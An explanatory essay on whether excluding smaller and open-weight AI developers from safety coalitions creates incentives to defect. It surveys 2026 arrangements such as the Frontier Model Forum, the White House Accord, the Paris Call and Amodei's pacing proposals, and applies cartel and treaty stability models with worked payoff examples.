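# Does excluding smaller and open-weight AI developers from safety coalitions create incentives to defect?

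## What does it mean to exclude a developer from a safety coalition?

A safety coalition is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) developers, with or without governments, that agrees to follow safety practices, share information or limit development. Coalitions rarely include every developer. A coalition may bar some developers, neglect to invite them or exempt them from its rules, and others decline to join. All of these developers are outsiders, and they can sell or give away what the members have promised to withhold.

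In a hypothetical case, six companies find in testing that their newest models can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. They agree to hold the models back for six months while defenders repair the weaknesses. In the second month, a seventh company, which never signed the agreement, posts a model of similar ability online for anyone to download. Attackers now have the capability the six wanted to keep from them. Customers who had been waiting start to build on the seventh company's model, and someone at each of the six companies questions the point of waiting another four months.

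The pact among the six companies is invented, but the seventh company's release has a real parallel. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that Quartz (2026) reported approached the performance of leading American systems at lower cost. The hypothetical case is possible because one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described a year earlier.

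### Open weights, distillation and the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and alter it. "Open source" is a stricter term that traditionally also requires the code, data and methods, which many supposedly open AI releases leave out. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can block a user, add a filter or switch the model off, but it can do none of this after an open-weight release. Users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and licences do little to stop them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence expressly forbade. Coalition members might therefore persuade an outsider to withdraw a closed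 product after its launch, but they have to reach any bargain with an open-weight developer before the release.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. Developers behind it can catch up partly by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. He has a commercial interest here, since his company's models are among those that others would want to copy. If he is right about the mechanism, outsiders' progress depends in part on the members' progress. The reach of a coalition's restraint then depends on leakage, the share of that restraint that outsiders undo by expanding, and pass-through,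 the share of a slowdown by the leaders that also slows outsiders because they learn from the leaders.

Smaller developers and open-weight developers are overlapping but distinct groups, though people often speak of them as one. Mistral, a French company much smaller than the American giants, is known for open weights. But Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, also released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025, and plenty of small firms never publish theirs. When an industry letter in July 2026 urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, its backers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, signed a few days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Open-weight models also vary widely in size. Among the ten text-generating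 models that users downloaded most from the repository Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

Excluding small developers is a different choice from excluding open-weight developers, and the two will meet different reactions. An exemption for small companies does not cover Meta, and a ban on open release applies even to a university laboratory whose model could hurt nobody.

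### What membership costs and what it brings

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, gives the most detailed account of what members might owe one another. Under this scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to contain it, and work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) added requirements for a pause across the whole frontier: several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each would have to verify that the others had stopped, and someone would have to decide when the pause began and ended. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities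 advance, is the most demanding thing a coalition can ask for. Many coalitions ask for less, such as common tests or incident reports.

In return, members get safety, but so does everybody else. If the six companies prevent a wave of network attacks, the seventh benefits without having contributed. Economists call this free-riding. A club benefit goes only to members, such as early warning of a threat, access to a market or protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an unusual one. At the highest capability levels, the policy recommends security strong enough to stop the best-equipped thieves from stealing a model's weights, but developers under a credible common regime would not have to treat each other as such thieves. Each developer that joins would then leave the others with one fewer potential thief to guard against.

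Legal protection is a more doubtful benefit of membership at present. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is the form a joint pause takes, as a clear example of illegal conduct, often without considering any justification. The firm commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Until Congress or the antitrust agencies provide an exemption, a company that signs a formal agreement to pause takes on legal risk that an outsider avoids. If an exemption covered only members, they would have the legal advantage instead.

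### Exclusion from the rules, the benefits and the decisions

"Exclusion" can mean at least three things, and they push a developer in different directions.

Excluding a developer from a coalition's rules exempts it from the duties that members accept. Amodei described industry proposals in 2026 that would test the most capable models, open or closed, and leave out less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends trying to spare smaller developers needless paperwork. An exempt developer has no grievance and little reason to seek membership, which would only bring it duties. It may also expand into whatever business the members have given up. How much this matters depends on the criterion for exemption. If the criterion is what a model can do, the exemption lapses when the model becomes dangerous. If it is company size, a small firm that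 distils a frontier model may stay exempt long after the reason for the exemption has gone.

A developer excluded from the benefits, by contrast, lacks the members' warnings, test results, legal protection or customers. The more these are worth, the more it wants to get in or build a substitute. A coalition can use this to put pressure on the developer, and withholding market access suits that purpose much better than withholding safety information. If the six companies discovered a trick that strips the safeguards from almost any model and told only one another, the seventh would keep shipping a vulnerable product, and the public would bear the consequences. The members may suffer as well, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry by destroying public trust in it.

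A developer can also be excluded from decisions about standards that it must then follow, because a government has turned them into law or large customers insist on them. It may suspect that those who wrote the rules chose ones that suit themselves. For example, monitoring every use of a model is routine for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but close to impossible for one that has published the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this difficulty and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Mistral reportedly committed to the code. Without such accommodation, a developer that had no say might contest the standard, lobby against it or move to another country. *The Role of Cooperation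 in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes AI companies as generally able to relocate with ease.

A developer can be in several of these positions at once. A startup may be exempt from the testing rules and also cut off from the threat reports, which spares it the work of testing but removes its reasons to join. A developer that refused a fair invitation is outside the coalition but was not excluded.

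### How an outsider can respond

An outsider has five broad options, and may combine them.

- It can free-ride, carrying on as before while the members pay for safety. Companies that follow a leader often do this with research as well.
- It can undercut the members, winning customers or position by doing what they have agreed not to do. The seventh company in the example did this, whether or not it meant to.
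- It can form a rival group with its own standards or political programme. This is most attractive to developers with a common complaint, such as rules that open-weight releases cannot satisfy.
- It can comply anyway, because its customers expect it, because it fears liability, or because its own staff think the members are right.
- It can seek entry, either on the existing terms or on condition that the terms change.

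None of this is defection, because a company can defect only from an agreement it has joined, either by breaking it or by leaving it.

### When restraint stops paying for members

The argument against exclusion has two steps. First the outsider responds, and then members see what it does and give up their own restraint. Either step can happen without the other. An outsider may take a lot of business from a coalition whose members maintain their restraint, and a coalition may collapse because its members distrust each other, even when outsiders do little.

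A simple model from Askell and colleagues shows how the second step works. Treat the other members as a single partner, and let p be the probability, in one company's estimate, that this partner keeps the agreement. The company's payoff is *a* if both keep it, *b* if the company keeps it alone, *c* if the company alone breaks it, and *d* if both break it. Keeping the agreement pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

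With illustrative payoffs of a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 5, the company should hold back if it thinks its partner is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose an outsider then releases a competing model, and a company loses customers worth 1.5 if it is holding back and none if it is not. The payoffs for restraint fall to 8.5 and 0.5, and the necessary level of trust rises to 90 per cent. If the loss is 2, restraint has no advantage even for a company certain that every other member will keep its word. If the loss is any larger, the members are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, although all would do better if all kept it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the position of the leading developers. In this example, the members face the dilemma only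 because of the outsider's release, which gave none of them a reason to trust the others less.

The model is crude. Askell and colleagues themselves noted that real cooperation comes in degrees, that companies may underinvest in safety without ever deciding to, and that if an agreement is unclear, it may be hard to tell whether a company has broken it. The model also leaves out the sense of futility in the invented case, where the harm members hoped to prevent is already under way.

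Companies have put this reasoning in writing. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept a set of plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It also promised to match its competitors' safety, delaying its own work if necessary, but only once it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, so a single careless rival is enough to leave the condition unmet. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another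 frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. That wording dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that countries, too, may see a trade-off between safety measures and progress at home, particularly if they think that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

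These texts are weaker evidence than they look. Such clauses give both companies more freedom, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The texts are also each company's own policy, so loosening them breaks no agreement. Their wording is still informative, because both clauses concern rivals at or near the frontier. A small developer far behind it would trigger neither, however recklessly it behaved. Both clauses also depend on what the rival does, regardless of whether anyone had asked it to join.

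### The admission test

Members react to what an outsider does, so excluding a developer causes them to defect only if exclusion changes what that developer does. The test in each case below is therefore whether the developer would have behaved differently if the coalition had admitted it.

In the case of the seven companies, the effect of exclusion depends on facts the story omits. If the seventh company's whole business depends on free downloads, it would have turned down an invitation, or signed and released the model anyway, and the six lost nothing by leaving it out. If it had never seen the other six's test results and believed its model was harmless, a shared report might have stopped the release, and the exclusion did real damage. If it would have agreed to hold the model back for two months but not six, admitting it would have produced a wider but weaker agreement. Whether that would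 be better depends on how quickly defenders can repair their networks.

Admitting a developer that was exempt from the coalition's rules would bind it to them, so we have to ask whether it would have obeyed. If a developer is already bound by the rules and lacks only the benefits or a vote, admission would give it those.

Nobody can observe how an excluded developer would have behaved as a member, so the evidence has to be indirect. It helps to know whether the developer asked to join and on what terms, whether similar developers behaved differently as members, and whether any outsider changed its behavior after a coalition admitted it. Comparing members with outsiders is the easiest of these checks but the most misleading, because coalitions tend to admit developers that were already inclined to comply. Members may therefore be more careful than outsiders even if joining didn't change their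 behavior.

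## Who is inside and outside the AI safety coalitions of 2026?

Whether admission would change a developer's conduct depends partly on whether the developer cannot meet an entry requirement, as may be the case for a startup, or could sign tomorrow but prefers not to. The table gives the terms of five arrangements that AI developers and governments made between 2023 and November 2026.

| Coalition | Members | Notable absentees | Admission rule | What members give up | What members gain |
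|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (list of June 2025) | xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Frontier capability, a safety record, three years of funding | Money, staff time, public safety guidelines | Workshops and other members' expertise |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at launch, among them Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Signature | A promise to hold back models whose risks they cannot contain | Reputation |
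| US voluntary testing programme | Companies that volunteer their models | Developers of open-weight models, reportedly exempt | Submission of a cutting-edge model | Time, and government access before release | Information sharing with the government |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Signature at the White House | Nothing enforceable | A seat where members discuss standards |
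| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and Cohere; six governments | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia; the US and Chinese governments | Open to new signatories | Risk disclosure, outside testing, shutdown mechanisms | Early warnings, common standards |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that belong to all four coalitions with member lists. Google and Meta are missing from the Paris Call, Microsoft from the Accord, and Amazon from both. So even a very large American developer can belong to one coalition but not another.

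### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that draws on its members' expertise to make frontier models safer. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations. Members have to take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

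None of these criteria concerns open weights, and Meta's open releases did not keep it out. Lack of scale excludes far more developers, because a ten-person startup or a university laboratory fails the capability test whether or not it publishes its weights. xAI could presumably pass that test, so its absence from the 2025 list must have another cause, such as its safety record, the cost or a lack of interest.

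The capability and safety criteria are likely to affect outsiders differently. A large company without published safety guidelines can write some within months, so the safety criterion gives it a reason to improve if it wants to join. A small company stays outside however careful it is, because being careful doesn't give it a frontier developer's computing power.

Non-members owe the Forum nothing, but they miss its benefits and, to a lesser degree, a say in its decisions, since practices the members adopt may become customary elsewhere. How much outsiders lose depends on what the members share. Distillation is a difficult case. American companies have warned officials about it for most of 2026, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and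 technology policy, accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from American models. Members could naturally use the Forum to compare notes on such attempts, but a warning about suspicious queries loses its value if it reaches the company that sent them. Members therefore have a better reason to withhold these warnings from some outsiders than to withhold most safety information. However, the capability criterion also excludes a small American developer that would benefit from the warnings because others are copying its model.

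### From Seoul to Paris

Governments have tried broader membership. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their methods for assessing severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and several open-weight developers, among them Meta, Mistral, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Nobody could enforce the commitments, but on paper these developers accepted a stricter duty than anything in the White House Accord two years later.

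The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed. Six are in the table, and the other four, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, are much smaller than the leading American companies. The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but his government did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were also at the meeting.

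ABC Color reported the terms. Developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build shutdown mechanisms and strengthen internal oversight. All signatories agreed to work towards a common evaluation framework, focusing particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a public repository and improve early warning of serious incidents. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty.

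The Call remains open to new signatories, so Google and Meta have not signed but nobody has barred them. The terms also make free-riding easy, because anyone can read a public repository, and if a government clarifies its liability law, the change will apply to every company that does business there. Only the early warnings could be limited to signatories, who have not yet decided how to organise them and have agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. A developer therefore has little to gain by signing except goodwill.

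Companies also have little to lose by signing the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has little force, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* added that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce it. These light demands may be why ten companies with such different businesses could agree. The promise of a shutdown mechanism, for example, is loose because it can have at most a limited meaning for the open-weight models that Mistral's users have already downloaded.

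### The American testing programme and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order outlining a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. This appears to be the order on AI innovation and security that Khan (2026) discusses. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told leading American companies how the programme would treat their Chinese competitors. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that open-weight models would be exempt. Its report focused on Chinese models but described the exemption as covering open-weight models in general, and the administration has said it wants to support American open-weight models. The framework may stay private.

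An exemption from a voluntary programme can make a practical difference, because closed American developers may feel pressure to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. A company with that experience may submit its next model early in the hope of avoiding worse disruption later. Moonshot faces no comparable pressure, so it can publish a model first and leave an American reviewer to test it afterwards.

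The decision exempts open-weight models from the rules because of how developers distribute them, so the exemption would not lapse as those models became more dangerous. The Straits Times called the decision a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

It is less clear that the exemption changed what any Chinese developer did. A Beijing company built on free downloads had little reason to volunteer its models to the American government and would probably have declined an invitation. By the admission test, the programme may have lost very little by excluding such companies. It more plausibly lost something by excluding an American open-weight developer, which might have submitted a model if officials had asked.

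On 29 September 2026, Trump and six chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, wording that nobody can violate. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies undertake to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

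Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral can ignore the Accord today without penalty, so being outside it mainly keeps them out of the meetings where decisions are made. That will matter if the six companies' standards ever become binding. Bessent's proposal for an independent AI regulator could make exclusion more serious. The regulator would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and The Straits Times reported that it would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Smaller developers would lose most if only the largest companies had that say.

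### Whom the pacing proposals would bind

None of these coalitions limits how fast its members may advance. Several 2026 proposals would, and they differ on who counts as a member.

Employees of frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and 1,171 people had signed it by the end of the month. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, as well as John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a much younger company. The signatories argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter binds nobody, including the signatories' employers, and does not name any developer or country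 to exclude from the effort. Schulman added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific. His essay of September proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside assessors the kind of continuing access that its employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
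- Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Democratic coordination is the step that would create a pacing coalition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggested that members might agree on checkpoints. For instance, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate, its developer would need specified alignment certifications before continuing. According to the firm, Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

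A company would be eligible if it worked at the frontier and was based in a democracy. This would exclude small developers for their capability and Chinese developers for their nationality, but an open-weight developer in France could join if its models were good enough. However, Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would cover those that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quoted that passage before attacking it. The voluntary agreement could include a frontier developer in Paris or Toronto that such a law might not reach.

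He would exclude Chinese developers from the coalition and also try to slow them down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he backed restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. The coalition would use these measures to try to limit leakage until global coordination succeeded. Chinese developers would be exempt from its rules but would have no access to its benefits or decisions. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises a related objection without the hostility.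 It argues that because the dangers fall on everyone, the institutions that govern them need the legitimacy that comes from letting those at risk help write the rules.

A company can admit evaluators on its own authority, and Holland & Knight observed that this requires no coordination with competitors. An agreement to slow down does require coordination, and in a footnote Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Smaller technology companies were less enthusiastic. Some joined lawmakers and regulators in asking whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust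 Waiver*.

### What changed at the end of November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved the emphasis from agreement to legislation. The essay appeared on 30 November and set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gave the fullest summary of them:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
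- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- All frontier companies would accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
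- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, pointed out that the power to block training is close to a licensing system. He also noted that Amodei had earlier considered limits on computing power but now preferred capability thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer.

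A law of this kind would not need an antitrust waiver, since companies that each obey a regulator have made no agreement with one another. It would also prevent any developer within its jurisdiction from staying outside. Diario TI reported that Amodei argued for compulsion because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, as in aviation or pharmaceuticals. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

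The lower boundary is still vague. Diario TI described the law as applying to frontier companies and sparing smaller ones, a preference that a Lawfare article had already traced through Amodei's earlier writing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) described the law as covering companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. A small company near the frontier would be exempt under the first description but covered under the second. Amodei proposed no numerical thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

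Meanwhile, Anthropic is trying out parts of the plan alone. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also use any model that advances the frontier only for safety and security research for the first 14 days after training. Amodei called these measures experiments and conceded that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. He also said American developers are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so neither measure alone would use up a lead of that size.

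Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's alternative within hours. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with the limits rising only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh found no government role, waiting period or enforcement in the proposal, and Diario TI said it relies on standards that companies agree among themselves. It would therefore bind only those that choose to join, and the agreement between competitors would raise the antitrust problem that legislation avoids.

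By early December 2026, there was still no pacing coalition to join or be excluded from. Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reported that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but any bill still needs the president's signature.

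### Openness, scale and nationality

The membership lists give little evidence that safety coalitions exclude developers for publishing their weights. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Accord. Nvidia signed the Accord two months after backing the industry letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Mistral signed the Paris Call, as did Hugging Face, whose main business is distributing open models. Only the American testing programme reportedly treats open-weight models as a separate category, and it does so to exempt them from a duty.

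The Forum excludes developers based on scale and safety record, while Amodei's proposals would exclude them based on capability and nationality. Nationality is hard to separate from openness in practice, because the open-weight developers that worry American companies most, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are also Chinese. Mistral's place in the Paris Call suggests that openness alone does not prevent a developer from joining it. No Chinese company is among the Call's first ten signatories, although anyone may sign, so formal barriers cannot fully explain the absence of Chinese companies. Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that at least one Chinese developer once saw some advantage in joining.

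However, Meta and Nvidia are imperfect evidence because both are rich enough to be welcome for other reasons, and Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. A small company that only publishes open weights would be a better test. It would fail the Forum's capability criterion but could join the Paris Call, which reserves few benefits for members.

Openness may matter more in future because of security requirements for very capable models. Amodei said in July that he does not support a ban on open-weight models, but his fifth principle would let regulators block a very capable model whose security does not match its capabilities. If security includes preventing outsiders from obtaining the weights, no open-weight model above the capability threshold could meet the standard, and the rule would effectively ban such models.

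## When does a coalition hold with some developers outside it?

Google and Meta could sign the Paris Call but have so far chosen not to. Economists who model cartels and environmental treaties would expect some developers to make that choice, because it is often best to stay outside a coalition that others have formed. Their models also show the conditions under which a coalition can survive even though outsiders do better than its members. We can use these conditions to work out when barring a developer ends the members' restraint and when it makes no difference.

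### Internal and external stability

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out a test for cartels that later work on treaties adopted. It considers an industry of n identical firms, k of which form a cartel. The members cut their output to raise the price. The outsiders take that price as given and sell as much as they like, so each earns more than a member does. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, whose promoter could expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

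Let π_d(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and π_c(k) an outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

π_c(k − 1) ≤ π_d(k).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

π_d(k + 1) ≤ π_c(k).

A stable cartel meets both conditions. A member thinking of leaving has to consider what outsiders would earn after it left, which may be much less than they earn now. Its departure lowers the price, and in an industry with few firms it can lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling freely.

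d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of firms always has a stable cartel. Start with a cartel of one and let outsiders join, one at a time, for as long as joining pays. When the process stops, no outsider wants to enter. No member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by doing so and all the firms are alike. The stable cartel may be small, however. In an example with simple demand and cost curves, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms. If the firms are so numerous that no single one affects the price, no cartel is stable.

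### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. An account by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one of his models. Each of N identical countries chooses how much pollution to abate. If a country abates q and all countries together abate Q, its net benefit is

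wQ − cq²/2,

where w is the value of each unit of abatement to every country and c determines how fast costs rise. A country acting alone abates w/c. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint benefit, each abates k times as much.

When a signatory leaves, it reduces its abatement to w/c. The remaining signatories also cut back a little, because they have one fewer country's benefit to consider. The departing country loses 2(k − 1)w²/c from the fall in total abatement and saves (k² − 1)w²/2c in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to k ≤ 3. The treaty can therefore keep at most three signatories, regardless of how many countries there are.

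A country that leaves a treaty saves an amount that rises with the square of the treaty's size, but loses an amount that rises only in proportion to it. Members of a large treaty each spend a lot on abatement, so each would save a lot by leaving, and the others would respond too mildly to deter it. In the FAO's example with ten countries, the stable treaty has three members. It raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise them to 200,000, so it achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

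The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. FAO reports that under other assumptions, the stable treaty may have no signatories or include every country. But when there are many countries, wide participation is stable only if cooperation would add very little to what they do anyway. By this reasoning, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty restrains them.

### Six developers: an illustration

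In this example with invented numbers, six identical developers each decide whether to be cautious, for instance by holding back dangerous models. A cautious developer gives up 2.5 and provides every developer, itself included, with a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none is cautious alone. Members of a coalition are cautious only if this leaves them better off as a group, which takes at least three members.

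| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – |

A coalition of three holds because no developer gains by leaving or joining. If a member left, leaving only two, caution would end and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. No larger coalition is stable. In a coalition of four, for example, a member can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 by leaving. If all six developers joined, their payoffs would total 21, twice the 10.5 they get when only three are cautious.

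The three outsiders would therefore decline an invitation, so barring them changes nothing, and their absence gives no member a reason to defect. But barring a fourth developer would end all restraint, because the two remaining members would no longer find caution worthwhile.

The coalition of three is also fragile because each member stays only because its departure would end everyone's caution. If the other two were sure to continue, a member could leave and receive 2 instead of 0.5. It might also leave hoping that an outsider would take its place, since an outsider would rather restore the coalition and get 0.5 than let it collapse and get 0. The example doesn't determine which three developers form the coalition, and each would prefer that the others do.

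Now suppose that outsiders undo 40 per cent of the members' restraint by expanding. This leakage reduces the value of one member's caution to each developer from 1 to 0.6. Four members would each gain 2.4 but give up 2.5, so they would not act. Five would each gain 3 and come out 0.5 ahead. The coalition can therefore hold without one developer, but if it bars two, the remaining four will give up their caution.

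Leakage would presumably disappear if the sixth developer joined, because nobody would be left to fill the gap. That developer would then get 3.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it would join unless it could earn more than 0.5 by undercutting the others. High leakage can make a complete coalition stable even though it makes small ones useless. If leakage reached 50 per cent, a coalition of five would only break even, and the sixth developer's decision would determine whether anyone was cautious.

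### When outsiders want to join

In the case without leakage, each member might also get a club benefit worth e, such as early warnings of attacks. An outsider facing a coalition of three would then get 3 by staying out and 1.5 + e by joining, so it would want to join once e exceeds 1.5. The threshold is the same for larger coalitions, because a joiner always gives up 2.5 and gets back 1 from its own caution. If e is above 1.5 and members can withhold the benefit from anyone who is not cautious, all six developers will join.

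In this example, when e is above that threshold, a developer that would have been cautious as a member proceeds without restraint if it is barred. If e is lower, barring the developer doesn't change its conduct, because it would have refused to join and proceeded without restraint anyway.

Each existing member gains 1 from an entrant's caution, so members will want to bar an applicant only if sharing the club benefit would reduce its value to each of them by more than 1. Most threat warnings are as useful to four companies as to three, but privileged access to customers can lose value when more companies share it. Suppose that access is worth 4 to each of three members but would be worth only 2.5 to each of four. If they admitted a fourth developer, each existing member would lose 1.5 and gain 1, so they would refuse. Joining would have raised the applicant's payoff from 3 to 4, and it would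 have been cautious. The three members remain loyal, since each has a payoff of 4.5, but the industry has three cautious developers instead of four.

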